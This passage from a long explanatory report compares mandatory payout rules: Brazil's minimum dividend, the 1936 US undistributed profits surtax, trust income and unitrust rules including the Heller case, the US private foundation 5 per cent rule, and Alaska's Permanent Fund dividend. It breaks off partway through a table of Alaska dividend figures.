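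The second test was designed to explain why some profitable companies paid no dividends. In the United States, companies that pay no dividends usually invest more than those that do, and the difference disappears in a crisis, when good projects become scarce. If Brazilian companies were also withholding dividends to fund good projects, they should show the same pattern. *Dividendo Mínimo Obrigatório e Oportunidades de Investimento*, the chapter that reports the test, compares the two groups in the four quarters before and four quarters after the financial crisis reached Brazil at the end of 2008. Martins left out companies with assets above R$3.41 billion because the companies that paid dividends were on average much larger.

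Before the crisis, the companies that paid nothing invested about as much as the others. After adjusting for size, operating profit, industry and other differences, the gap in quarterly fixed-asset growth was 0.2 percentage points, not statistically distinguishable from zero. During the crisis, their fixed assets grew 2.8 points faster. Martins found a similar increase in a stricter test that followed the same companies over time, but it was no longer statistically significant with more controls. Among the more indebted half of companies, the increase remained, at 4.7 points, but was only weakly significant.

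Martins inferred that, outside a credit crisis, companies withheld dividends mainly so that controlling shareholders could take value from other shareholders. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not trace any money to a controlling shareholder. A company may also hold cash because it fears that lenders will stop lending. The indebted companies' extra investment during the crisis fits that explanation well. Martins accepted it for those companies in 2008 but found no sign in the earlier years that paying dividends reduced later investment.

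### Whether the rule reduces investment

Later research was less favourable to the rule. In *Mandatory dividend and corporate investment*, Vancin and Kirch (2020) used 212,595 yearly observations of listed companies in 47 countries between 2000 and 2016. They matched companies in the five countries with mandatory dividends to companies elsewhere by cash flow, growth prospects, size, industry, national income and legal protection for investors. Investment was lower under mandatory dividends by 1.3 per cent of assets. They describe this as a fall of about 25 per cent, because the average company in the whole sample invested 5.1 per cent of its assets.

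When they compared Brazil only with Russia, India, China and South Africa, the gap was 2 per cent of assets, or almost 40 per cent of average investment, but it was only weakly significant. They also criticised Martins and Novaes for grouping companies that pay only the minimum with those that choose to pay more. The law does not constrain the second group, which is the majority, so averaging the two could hide a harmful effect on the first.

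The criticism is fair, but the international comparison also has a serious weakness. Only 3.6 per cent of the observations come from countries with mandatory dividends, and those five countries differ from the rest in many ways that matching on income and legal protection cannot remove. Brazilian companies, for example, have long faced expensive credit, which would reduce investment under any dividend law. None of the five countries adopted or abolished its rule during the sample period, so Vancin and Kirch could not compare the same companies with and without one.

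*Profit distribution and regulation* avoids the problem by looking only at Brazil. It compares companies that paid only the minimum with those that paid more, using 1,654 dividend distributions from 2008 to 2015. Investors valued an extra real of cash more highly in the companies that paid only the minimum. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such companies keep cash so that their controlling shareholders can misuse it, and suggests that some of them had good uses for the money.

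The results for investment were the opposite. The mandatory dividend appeared to reduce investment only in companies that paid more than they had to. If the rule were leaving companies short of cash, the effect should have appeared among those paying the minimum. According to the study, the statistical method may be at fault, since the same people decide on dividends and investment together, and the result on the value of cash is more reliable. Together, the Brazilian studies do not settle whether the harm from lost investment outweighs the benefit of preventing abuse.

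### The 2022 consultation and the Petrobras dispute

In September 2022 SEAE recommended that Brazil reform the rule. It argued that mandatory dividends force companies to replace their own money with expensive loans, which reduces investment and makes it harder for new companies to compete. Eight of the 25 largest American companies paid no dividend as of 2020, including Amazon, Google and Tesla. SEAE also pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when financial regulators in many countries restricted dividends to keep cash in the banks. Brazil's regulator could block only the part of a bank's dividend above the legal minimum, because an administrative order cannot override a statute.

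The argument about banks is strong. A bank's managers can skip the minimum dividend if they report that the bank's finances cannot support it, but in a crisis the regulator may want banks to keep their cash before any manager is willing to say so, and a bank failure can harm many people besides its shareholders. The argument about new companies is weaker, because SEAE's own examples show that a company can promise almost nothing if it chooses its share structure and managers' pay carefully. SEAE also relied heavily on the work of Vancin and Kirch and thanked them for helping to start its inquiry, so its opinion adds little independent evidence.

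Congress had already relaxed the rule for smaller companies in 2021. Unlisted companies with yearly revenue of up to R$78 million may now set their dividends freely if their bylaws don't specify a dividend, as long as they respect preferred shareholders' priority. The CVM may also waive the rule for smaller listed companies. SEAE (2022) then invited the public to comment on the whole rule by 20 November of that year. The mandatory dividend was still in force in June 2024, when Bon and Beloch (2024), in *Retained dividends reignite debate over the allocation of corporate profits*, described a new dispute over the profit left after a company pays it.

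The dispute concerned Petrobras, an oil company whose largest shareholder is the Brazilian state. Its management proposed keeping part of its earnings in a "capital remuneration" reserve, and other investors objected. The government later changed the proposal so that shareholders would receive half of the net profit left after the required allocations.

Brazilian companies may retain the remaining profit only for purposes that the law lists, such as a reserve defined in the bylaws or a spending plan, usually of up to five years, that shareholders approve. The combined total of most kinds of reserve cannot exceed the company's share capital, and the company must distribute any profit it cannot assign to a permitted purpose. But the controlling shareholder usually has enough votes to approve a spending plan. Many companies also publish a dividend policy, but Bon and Beloch note that the board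 can change it and the controlling shareholder can ignore it. Minority shareholders therefore have a much weaker claim to the remaining profit than to the mandatory dividend, which is usually 25 per cent of adjusted profit.

### The American tax on undistributed profits

The United States briefly tried to get ordinary companies to pay out their profits by taxing the profits they kept. President Franklin Roosevelt proposed the tax in March 1936 because the government needed revenue and wealthy shareholders were avoiding personal income tax by leaving profits inside companies. He wanted it to replace the existing taxes on corporate profit, but Congress kept the ordinary corporate income tax and added a surtax on undistributed profits.

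The surtax rate rose with the share of its income a company retained. The table shows the surtax for a company with income of 100 after ordinary corporate tax.

| Part of income retained | Rate on that part | Total surtax if the company retains up to the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 7% | 0.70 |
| 10 to 20 | 12% | 1.90 |
| 20 to 40 | 17% | 5.30 |
| 40 to 60 | 22% | 9.70 |
| 60 to 100 | 27% | 20.50 |

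Unlike Brazil's law, the surtax set no minimum dividend. Managers could keep everything if the company paid 20.50. Banks and insurers were exempt, and small companies paid lower rates.

William Christie and Vikram Nanda found in a 1994 article that companies responded by paying larger dividends, and that share prices rose, on average, on news of the proposal. A new tax on companies would normally lower their value, so the rise suggests that investors expected to gain from managers controlling less cash. Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard found in 1995 that the companies that retained a lot of profit despite the high rates tended to be smaller and faster-growing. The surtax therefore fell hardest on companies that had good uses for the money and few other ways to raise it.

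Business groups, including the United States Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, campaigned against the surtax. They argued that it stopped companies from saving for bad years and held back small firms. The economy fell into a severe recession in 1937, and opponents blamed the surtax for making it worse. In 1938 Congress reduced the penalty for retaining profit to at most 2.5 percentage points of tax. Roosevelt objected but let the bill become law without signing it. Congress let the remaining surtax expire after 1939.

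## Trusts and foundations that must pay out each year

The person who sets up a trust usually decides its payout rule, whereas legislatures set the rules for companies. Trustees hold property and must manage it for other people's benefit. Under a will, they might have to pay all the income to a widow (the income beneficiary) for life and then give the capital to the children (the remainder beneficiaries). The payout rate is 100 per cent, and the base is the trust's income.

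If the trustees withhold income, the widow or someone with legal authority to act for her can sue them. A court can order them to pay, make them cover a loss from their own money, or remove them. This is much better protection than REIT shareholders have.

But the widow's right is worth only as much as the trust's income, which depends on the investments the trustees choose. Trust law traditionally counted interest, dividends and rent as income, and treated a rise in an investment's price as capital. If the trustees hold $1 million in bonds that pay 6 per cent, the widow receives $60,000 a year. If they then sell the bonds and buy shares that pay dividends of 1.5 per cent and rise in price by 6 per cent a year, the trust earns more in total, but her income falls to $15,000. The trustees still pay her every dollar of income, so they have not broken the payout rule. If dividends rise in line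 with share prices, she must wait 24 years to receive $60,000 again, and by then the children's capital will be worth about $4 million.

Trustees also have a duty to balance the interests of the widow and the children, and a court might decide that this switch neglected the widow. But no law fixes how much income is enough, so she would have to prove that the trustees had left her too little. Trustees can fail the children too. Rosenblatt (2006), writing for New York's highest court in *Matter of Heller*, explained that under the state's older law a trustee who invested for high income gave up growth while inflation eroded the capital.

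### Marital trusts

American tax law gives married people a strong reason to require yearly income payments from any trust they leave to a spouse. Property left to a surviving spouse is generally free of federal estate tax, but if it goes into a trust, this relief normally depends on the spouse's right to receive all the income at least once a year. In the most common type of trust, which Congress introduced in 1981, nobody else may receive any of the property while the spouse is alive. The tax then falls due when the spouse dies. At the top rate of 40 per cent, the relief can postpone up to $400,000 of tax on each $1 million that would otherwise be taxable at the first death.

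The relief depends on what the trust's terms entitle the spouse to receive, so the tax authority can check the terms when the first spouse dies, but the survivor has to enforce the payments afterwards. Treasury regulations offer some protection against trustees who favour growth. If the trustees may keep property that yields little or no income, the spouse must generally have the power to make them replace it with property that produces income.

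### Thellusson's will

Some people have used trusts to forbid payouts. The Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010) describes the best-known case, the will of Peter Thellusson, a London merchant banker who died in 1797. Thellusson left his widow more than £2,000 a year and each of his six children a legacy, on top of large sums his sons had already received. About £600,000 remained, which was more than a much-noticed government loan from the Bank of England in 1790. He put this money in a trust and ordered the trustees to spend all its income on more land.

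Thellusson's will required the income to accumulate until the death of the last survivor among his sons, his grandsons and certain great-grandchildren, counting only those born or conceived in his lifetime. The eldest male descendant of each son would then take a third of the fund. Nobody alive when Thellusson died could receive any of it. One calculation at the time put the fund at more than £19 million after 70 years at 5 per cent. People feared that so much private wealth might threaten the nation's economic independence or even the power of the Crown, according to the Ministry of Justice's explanatory notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*.

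The family went to court nine months after Thellusson's death. In 1799 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Loughborough, called the will "unkind" and "illiberal" but upheld it. English law already let people delay the final ownership of their property until 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. The judges saw no legal reason why Thellusson could not withhold the property's income for that long too. The House of Lords reached the same result in 1805.

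By then Loughborough had persuaded Parliament to change the law for future wills. Under the Accumulations Act 1800, people could order trustees to accumulate income for only one of four periods:

- the life of the person who set up the trust
- 21 years from that person's death
- the childhood of anyone alive or in the womb at that death
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income as an adult.

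Once the permitted period ended, the income went to whoever would have received it without the order to accumulate. The Act therefore let trustees keep all the income for 21 years but then required them to start paying it out, even if the person who made the will had wanted them to wait longer.

Thellusson's own trust ran until 1856, because the Act did not apply to it. In 1859 the fund held little more than half a million pounds. George Keeton, a legal historian quoted by the Scottish Law Commission, attributed the shortfall to the efforts of the family and the lawyers. The litigation lasted about 60 years and cost around £150,000.

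Legal costs alone cannot account for the gap. At 5 per cent, £600,000 would have grown to about £10.7 million by 1856. Losing the whole £150,000 in legal costs on the first day would have reduced the final fund by only about £2.7 million. The forecast return was also too high. Lord Brougham, a later Lord Chancellor, put the estate's income at nearly £20,000 a year when Thellusson died, which is about 3.3 per cent of £600,000. By 1831 it had risen to only about £22,000, so the trustees cannot have reinvested much of the income successfully. The living members of the family went without this money for decades, and their descendants gained very little as a result.

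### England's repeal of the limit

England and Wales abolished most of the limit through section 13 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, which took effect on 6 April 2010. HMRC's *Trusts, Settlements and Estates Manual*, the British tax authority's guide for its staff, explains that newer non-charitable trusts can accumulate income for as long as they exist. The Act allows most interests under a trust to remain unsettled for up to 125 years. If £1 million earns 4 per cent a year after costs and tax, it grows to about £2.3 million in 21 years and about £135 million in 125. The old limits still apply to older trusts and to wills signed before the Act took effect.

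The Scottish Law Commission set out the case for reform in 2010 while reviewing Scotland's version of the rule. Parliament had acted in 1800 largely because it feared that landed estates would become too powerful, and the Commission thought this reason was out of date. The rules had also become so technical that people broke them by accident. The Commission saw more merit in another argument for some limit, that the dead should not control what later generations do with property.

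Charitable trusts in England and Wales can still accumulate income only for a limited period, normally 21 years. Treating them differently from other trusts makes sense because a charity usually has no named income beneficiary who would notice the hoarding and go to court.

### New meanings of income

In the United States, the bigger change has been to the meaning of "income". New York's Prudent Investor Act of 1994 told trustees to consider the total return on their investments, which includes income and growth. But a trustee who invested for growth could leave the income beneficiary with very little, because the growth still counted as capital. In 2001 the state gave trustees two ways to avoid this problem.

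The first is the power to adjust. A trustee can move money between capital and income if the result is fair and reasonable to all the beneficiaries. In the earlier example, a trustee whose shares paid only $15,000 in dividends could add $25,000 of capital to the widow's payment. Kutzin's *New Rules For Trustees In New York* explains that the trustee may consider several factors, starting with the intention of the person who set up the trust. A trustee who is also a beneficiary of the trust cannot use this power.

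Trustees can instead convert the trust into a unitrust, which pays a fixed percentage of its market value each year. In New York the rate is 4 per cent. For the first three years, it applies to the trust's value on the first business day of the year. From the fourth year, it applies to the average of that value and those for the two previous years. Any income above the 4 per cent becomes capital. The table shows the first year's payment from a trust worth $1 million.

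| Investments | Interest or dividends | Growth | Paid under an income rule | Paid by a 4% unitrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Bonds and shares | 35,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
| Shares | 15,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |

Trustees of a unitrust cannot cut this year's payment by buying shares with low dividends. Over time, the widow and the children both gain if the trust earns a higher total return, so they have less to argue about. But converting an existing trust to a unitrust can move a lot of money between them. A widow whose trust holds bonds loses $20,000 a year, while one whose trust holds shares gains $25,000.

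By about 2005 most states had passed a law that allowed unitrust conversions, adjustments or both, according to the trade article *Cinderella's Revenge*. Since 2004, federal tax rules have generally accepted unitrust payments of 3 to 5 per cent as income if state law allows them. A marital trust can therefore convert without losing its tax relief.

### The Heller case

Jacob Heller, who died in 1986, left most of his estate in a trust for his wife, Bertha. She was to receive all its income each year, or $40,000 if that was more. After her death the capital would go to Heller's four children, with 30 per cent for each daughter and 20 per cent for each son. The sons, Herbert and Alan, became the trustees in 1997. From then until 2001, Bertha received an average of about $190,000 a year.

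In March 2003 the sons converted the trust to a unitrust, and Bertha's income fell from $190,000 a year to about $70,000. At a payout rate of 4 per cent, that implies a trust worth about $1.75 million, so her earlier income had been nearly 11 per cent of its value. Rosenblatt noted that a conversion can cut payments sharply when a trust holds investments that yield a lot but do not grow, as this one did. If the trust kept earning $190,000, it would add $120,000 a year to its capital, and the two trustees' combined share of that would be $48,000.

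The sons also backdated the conversion to 1 January 2002. When trustees do this, New York law requires them to recover whatever they have overpaid for completed years. If Bertha received her usual income in 2002, she would have owed the trust about $120,000.

Her daughter Sandra Davis sued on her behalf, arguing that trustees could not choose a conversion from which they would gain. The court disagreed, because the legislature had expressly barred trustees with a personal interest from using the power to adjust but had not included that ban in the unitrust law it passed at the same time. The sons also owed duties to their sisters, who stood to gain from the conversion as well. The court also held that backdating was lawful.

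The legislature may have worried less about unitrusts because the trustee cannot choose the amount of each payment. But the Heller figures show that a trustee can gain just as much by deciding to convert. The court gave Bertha some protection by holding that judges must examine such conversions with special care, and it left a lower court to decide whether this one was fair.

Conversion can also help an income beneficiary. In *Matter of Moore (Smithers)*, a New York state judge converted a trust of about $6 million because its only income beneficiary, Marian, needed more money for health care. At the 4 per cent rate, she would receive about $240,000 a year. Given her age and the size of the trust, the judge concluded that the higher payments would not exhaust it during her lifetime.

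### Moving assets to a new trust

Trustees can sometimes escape a trust's terms by moving its assets into a new trust with different terms, which lawyers call decanting. It usually relies on a trustee's discretion to give capital to a beneficiary. Instead of handing over the money, the trustee puts it in a new trust for that person. For example, if the old trust entitled a daughter to her share of the capital at 30, the new one might let the trustees decide when to pay her. New York passed the first state law on decanting in 1992, and many other states have followed.

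Decanting is less of a threat to someone who already has a right to all the income. Trustees who have no discretion over capital usually cannot use decanting to change what anyone receives. New York law and the Uniform Trust Decanting Act, a model law published in 2015, also forbid trustees to use it to reduce a beneficiary's current right to mandatory income payments. People who expect to receive money later have weaker protection.

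### The American foundation rule

An American private foundation is a charitable body that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Donors receive a tax deduction for giving to it, though a working charity may not see the money for decades. No particular charity has a right to the money, so nobody can sue for a missed payment as the widow can, and the government has to enforce any payout rule.

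Congress first considered a payout rule in 1950. Troyer recounts in *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* that the Treasury wanted foundations to distribute nearly all their net income. The House voted to tax investment income that foundations kept, but the Senate removed the tax. The final law took away a foundation's tax exemption if it accumulated an "unreasonable" amount of income or kept it for an unreasonable time. An IRS training text attributes the failure of this test to its subjectivity, since officials had to judge each foundation's reasons for saving.

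Meanwhile, advisers were recommending foundations to business owners to avoid estate tax and keep control of their companies. Troyer quotes a 1960 *Business Week* article calling control the real motive behind most foundations. A rule requiring foundations to pay out only their income would have done little about this. A foundation with $100 million of shares in a family company that pays a 1 per cent dividend has an income of only $1 million from them, and the family may be able to set the dividend.

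The Treasury recommended in 1965 that foundations distribute all their income within a year, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 went further, requiring foundations to pay out all their net income or 6 per cent of the market value of their assets, whichever was higher (Salmon 2023, *Private Foundations and the 5 Percent Payout Rule*). The foundation with $100 million of family shares would have owed $6 million instead of $1 million.

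*Foundational Rules at Fifty* (2020) describes how the Senate made the payout requirement stricter after a private commission reported concerns about how foundations invested and how much they distributed. The Senate Finance Committee also proposed ending each foundation's tax exemption after 40 years, which would have forced most foundations to spend their capital or become public charities. The full Senate rejected that limit.

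### From income to 5 per cent of assets

Congress chose 6 per cent because it assumed foundations would earn 8 per cent and lose 2 per cent to inflation. Inflation was much higher in the 1970s, and average returns after inflation were negative. Congress lowered the rate to 5 per cent in 1976. For tax years from 1982, it also dropped the income test, so the required payout was based only on a percentage of assets, according to a Treasury regulation reproduced by Counsel Stack.

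The second change could matter more than the first. A foundation with $10 million in bonds paying 9 per cent would have had to distribute $900,000 under the income test, but only about $500,000 afterwards. There was a good argument for letting it keep the rest, because when inflation is high, much of a bond's interest only makes up for the falling value of the capital, and a foundation that pays out all the interest gets poorer every year.

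Salmon, writing for the Philanthropy Roundtable, a group that represents donors, argues that the original rule did serious damage. Nearly 5,000 foundations, about 15 per cent of those that mainly made grants, had closed by 1974. But the 1969 Act also taxed foundations' investment income, banned many dealings with their donors and required more paperwork, so the payout rule was not the only reason to close. The closures do not show that charities lost money overall, because a foundation that closes must generally give its assets to charity.

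### How the rule works now

A foundation calculates its required payout from the average market value of its investments over the year, leaving out property it uses directly for charity, such as a museum building. It subtracts 1.5 per cent for operating cash and takes 5 per cent of the rest. A foundation with $10 million of investments must distribute $492,500, before a small adjustment for tax.

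A foundation has until the end of the following year to distribute the required amount. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* (2015), it then owes a tax of 30 per cent on any shortfall. If it does not distribute the shortfall within 90 days of a notice from the IRS, it owes a second tax equal to the whole shortfall. A foundation that withheld $200,000 would first owe $60,000 and then another $200,000, so it would lose more by keeping the money than by giving it away. This penalty is much stronger than the one for REITs.

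Under a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, a foundation that pays out too little only because it undervalued its assets can avoid the 30 per cent tax if it had a reasonable excuse and makes up the difference.

The Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* notes that the tax falls on the foundation, not its managers. The penalty therefore leaves less money for the charities it is meant to help. A state attorney general might try to recover the money from a manager who had neglected a legal duty, but would have to bring a separate case.

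### What counts towards the 5 per cent

Besides grants, foundations can count the reasonable cost of running their charitable work, such as staff salaries and office rent, toward their required payout. A foundation that buys a building to exhibit its paintings can count the purchase, according to an example in Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4942(a)-3 Qualifying distributions defined*. It can also count money set aside for a future project under certain conditions. An IRS example includes funds reserved for building a hospital. The cost of managing investments does not count, according to Cambridge Associates' *Foundation Annual Investment Pool Returns*.

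The law professor Ray Madoff has criticised the rule on administrative costs, particularly as it applies to small family foundations. A foundation that must distribute $492,500 can pay $100,000 in salaries to the founder's relatives for charitable work and give only $392,500 to charities. The salaries must be reasonable, but the relatives have some influence over how much work the foundation gives them. Some administration is worth paying for, however, because a foundation that never checks its grants may waste them.

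Lawmakers have tried to narrow what counts toward the required payout. Salmon reports that a House bill in 2003 would have excluded all administrative expenses. A Senate bill of 2021, the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act, would have excluded the administrative costs of family members who worked for the foundation. Neither proposal became law.

### Donor-advised funds

A foundation can also meet the rule by paying into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction and can later recommend which working charities receive the money. The public charity legally owns the account but normally follows the donor's advice. In 1991, the investment firm Fidelity won IRS approval to set up a charity for such accounts, according to BC Law Magazine's *A Charitable Sleight of Hand* (2017). These funds have no payout requirement, so the donor can distribute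 the money within a year or leave it there indefinitely.

Berman (2020), in *The Private Charity Lacunae*, traces the growth of donor-advised funds to the 1969 Act. Congress sharply distinguished private foundations, which it regulated closely, from public charities, which it trusted more. A donor-advised fund gives one donor much of the influence that a foundation would, but it is classed with public charities.

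If a foundation with $10 million pays $492,500 into such an account, it has complied with the rule, even if the same family advises on the account and the money stays invested for 20 years. The payment also reduces the foundation's assets, which lowers its required payout the next year. A family could repeat this every year and gradually move its charitable money into accounts that the 5 per cent rule does not cover.

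Salmon describes these transfers as rare. The 2021 Senate bill would have stopped foundations from counting them toward their required payout. Madoff prefers a more general remedy. In a January 2026 interview quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Madoff on Policy Fixes for Charitable Giving*, Madoff argued that foundations and donor-advised funds should have to distribute their money within a set time. Such a deadline would resemble the Accumulations Act but would cover capital as well as income.

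### What foundations pay in practice

Unlike most REITs, a typical foundation pays out close to its legal minimum. The IRS's *Domestic Private Foundations, Tax Year 2022* (2026) reports a median payout of 5.71 per cent of assets, compared with 5.5 per cent for 2019. Flannery (2023) analysed tax returns from 2015 to 2021 and found medians just above 5 per cent.

A survey by the research organisation Candid found that many foundations pay out close to the minimum. Sato (2026), in *Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?*, reports results for 288 independent foundations, of which 142 paid between 5 and 5.4 per cent in 2025, 30 paid less than 5 per cent and 33 paid more than 10. The median had been 5 per cent for five years, through a pandemic and a surge in inflation. One foundation said it "backed into" its rate by working out what the law required. Only 8 per cent of the foundations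 contacted responded, so the exact shares may be unreliable, but the tax returns show a similar pattern.

Sato concludes that foundations treat the minimum payout as a maximum. The clustering of payouts near 5 per cent suggests that the rule affects what foundations pay, since many would probably pay less without it. The rule may also have persuaded some boards that 5 per cent is the proper amount, when they might otherwise have chosen more.

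Salmon instead cites average payout rates of between 7 and 9 per cent for 2008 to 2018 as evidence that foundations are not hoarding. But a few foundations that spend heavily can raise the average while the median stays near 5 per cent. In Candid's surveys, the average was between 6.7 and 7.5 per cent while the median stayed at 5. The higher figures also compare each year's giving with the average value of assets over three years, which makes the rate look higher when markets are rising.

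The median and the simple average don't show what happens to most of the money, because foundations with at least $100 million held 68.3 per cent of the assets but made up only 1.5 per cent of the foundations filing returns for 2022. *Many Large Private Foundations Fail to Pay Out 5% of Assets* reports that John Seitz, who tracks foundations' investments, analysed 36 of the 40 largest and found that 17 paid out less than 5 per cent on average over five years.

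The 17 may not all have broken the law, because a foundation has an extra year to make each payment, which makes its rate look low while its assets are growing. It can also use credit for paying more than the minimum in earlier years. But the results suggest that the richest foundations are not the ones pulling the average up.

### Income and asset value compared

The 5 per cent rule is harder to avoid by choosing investments that pay little income, but it relies on foundations valuing their assets honestly. If a foundation values a $10 million stake in a family company at $7 million, it cuts its required payout by about $148,000 a year.

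The base also determines who bears the managers' costs. If the trustees of an income trust charge an extra $10,000 against income, the widow receives $10,000 less that year. In a 4 per cent unitrust, the same charge reduces the trust's value by $10,000 and her next payment by at most $400. The remainder beneficiaries bear most of the loss, and they may not notice it for years.

An income rule leaves the original investments in place, although inflation may reduce their value. But if a foundation each year earns 4 per cent above inflation and must pay out 5 per cent of its assets, it will have about 60 per cent of its original purchasing power after 50 years. This would suit someone who thinks charity is more urgent now, but not a donor who wanted a permanent foundation.

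Payments based on asset value also fall with the market, although averaging softens the drop. If a New York unitrust is worth $1 million for two years and then $600,000, its average value is about $867,000, so the income beneficiary receives about $34,700 instead of the $24,000 that the latest value alone would give. The trustees must then pay out 5.8 per cent of the trust's current value, perhaps by selling shares at low prices. Public funds that adopt a percentage draw, as Alaska's has, face the same choice between steady payments and protecting the capital. A proposed AI fund that would pay a 5 per cent dividend would face it too.

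## The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has sent an equal yearly dividend to nearly everyone who lives there. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil and mineral revenue. A formula in state law set the amount until 2015. Since 2016, politicians have set it in the annual budget, and in most years residents have received less than half of what the formula would have given them.

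### The 1976 amendment

In the mid-1970s Alaska expected large oil revenues. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save some of the money for later generations and to stop politicians from wasting it, according to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment by about two to one.

The amendment requires the state to put at least 25 per cent of its mineral royalties, lease payments and some related revenue into a permanent fund. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income, so spending it would require another constitutional amendment. The fund's income goes to the general fund, the state's main account, "unless otherwise provided by law".

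The amendment does not mention a dividend. Its drafters left that choice to the legislature, though they knew a dividend was possible, since a committee report listed paying residents among the ways a future legislature might use the income.

Since 1982 the state has kept the fund's income in a separate account, now called the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend through an ordinary appropriation (its yearly authorisation to spend public money). *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026) reports that the whole fund was worth $91.9 billion in June 2026. About $73.8 billion was principal, including gains on investments the fund had not yet sold. The other $18.1 billion was in the earnings reserve, with $4.0 billion already committed to the next year's budget.

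The constitution protects the principal from spending but not from inflation. Legislators can move money from the reserve into the principal to offset inflation. They moved nothing for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, although the corporation estimated that doing so fully would have taken $1.5 billion.

### The formula

The legislature's first dividend law, passed in 1980, gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the United States Supreme Court held that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The state therefore paid every eligible resident the same amount, starting with $1,000 in 1982.

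The formula that followed is still in state law:

1. The corporation adds up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years and takes 21 per cent of the total.
2. It transfers half of the result to a separate dividend fund.
3. The Department of Revenue divides the money by the number of eligible residents.

If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, 21 per cent would be $4.2 billion and half of that would be $2.1 billion. With 600,000 eligible residents, each would receive $3,500. The department also subtracts running costs and makes a few other adjustments, which usually lower the dividend by less than $100.

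An average year's income is 20 per cent of the five-year total, so the formula pays out slightly more than half of an average year's income. The 21 per cent cannot exceed the latest year's income plus the balance of the earnings reserve, so the formula cannot overdraw the reserve.

The dividend formula uses realised income, so a rise in an investment's price counts only once the fund sells the investment. The dividend therefore depends partly on when the fund's managers choose to sell. In fiscal year 2026 the fund's income was $10.1 billion under ordinary accounting rules but $8.2 billion under the formula.

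The dividend also varies a lot, even with five years of averaging. It was $878 in 2012 and $2,072 in 2015. If a year in which the fund earned $8 billion replaces a year of $2 billion in the calculation, each of 600,000 recipients gets $1,050 more. In Alaska Public Media's *Why Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins thinks he can win the Alaska governor's race* (2026), Kreiss-Tomkins, a former legislator who won the 2026 election for governor, blames the fund's change of investments. He says the fund held only bonds when it began, but now also owns shares, property and private companies, whose returns vary much more.

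### The 2016 veto

Oil prices fell sharply in the mid-2010s. The state's deficit averaged $3 billion a year from fiscal year 2014 to 2018, and its two main savings accounts fell from $16 billion to under $2 billion, according to committee minutes from the Alaska Legislature (2025).

In May 2016 the legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker used his line-item veto to cut this to $695.65 million. Legislators could have restored the money with a three-quarters majority, but they met in July without voting on it. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what the formula would have paid.

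Walker said the fund would otherwise have run out in four years, according to Juneau Empire's *Walker limits PFD checks to $1,000*. This can only have been true of the earnings reserve, because the constitution protects the principal. An empty reserve would still have left no money for dividends.

At first the state left the withheld money unspent in the reserve. Angela Rodell, who ran the corporation at the time, later said nobody had told Alaskans what the money was for. Much like the company managers Jensen described, the state was in effect retaining earnings, and it had not yet decided how to use them.

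### Why the formula does not bind the budget

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the formula transferred the money automatically, so it needed no appropriation and the governor had nothing to veto.

Alaska's constitution forbids the state to dedicate revenue to a special purpose, because its framers wanted every programme to compete for money each year. The 1976 amendment added an exception for dedications "as provided in section 15", the section that created the fund. The plaintiffs argued that this exception covered the whole section, including the sentence that lets the legislature decide by law where the fund's income goes. On their reading, a law that sent the income to residents would be a lawful dedication.

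The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in August 2017. It read "provided" as "supplied". Section 15 itself supplies one dedication, the 25 per cent of mineral revenue that goes into the fund. At most, the sentence about income would let a later legislature create another dedication, and the court thought permitting a dedication was different from providing one.

The court also considered statements from 1976. The plaintiffs wanted a large change to how the state budgets, but they could not point to any legislator who had described such a change at a hearing. In a newspaper column supporting the amendment, Hammond had told voters that the income would be available for general appropriation. The court concluded that the dividend must compete for yearly funding like other state programmes. It also upheld the veto because Walker had changed the amount of the appropriation, not its purpose.

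The historical evidence seems stronger than the argument about the word "provided." McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, objects that "supplied" is neither a common nor an ordinary reading of the word in that context. McGee was not neutral, having represented three residents who supported the plaintiffs, but the objection is reasonable.

Winning the argument that the constitution allowed the dedication might not have saved the dividend. The trial judge had ruled against the plaintiffs on the separate ground that the transfer would still need an appropriation, which the governor could veto. The higher court never had to decide whether that was right.

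The ruling left the formula in state law, but residents cannot enforce it in court the way the income beneficiary of a trust can enforce a payout rule. The legislature can now depart from the formula in any year without repealing it.

### What residents have received since

Legislators set the 2017 dividend at $1,100 themselves. The next year they began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services as well. Under a percent-of-market-value draw, the state withdraws a set percentage, currently 5 per cent, of the fund's average value over several years. Legislators argue every year about how to divide the draw between dividends and services.

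The table compares what residents received with what the formula would have paid. Payments up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the 2026 figure comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The last column shows how much of the draw the legislature appropriated for dividends, excluding separate energy relief payments. Its figures up to the 2024 dividend come from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025).

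| Dividend year | Fiscal year | Paid ($) | Energy relief included ($) | Formula dividend ($) | Dividend's share of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2017 | 1,022 | 0 | about 2,100 | no draw yet |
| 2017 | 2018 | 1,100 | 0 | about 2,300 | no draw yet |
| 2018 | 2019 | 1,600 | 0 | over 2,300 | 37.6% |
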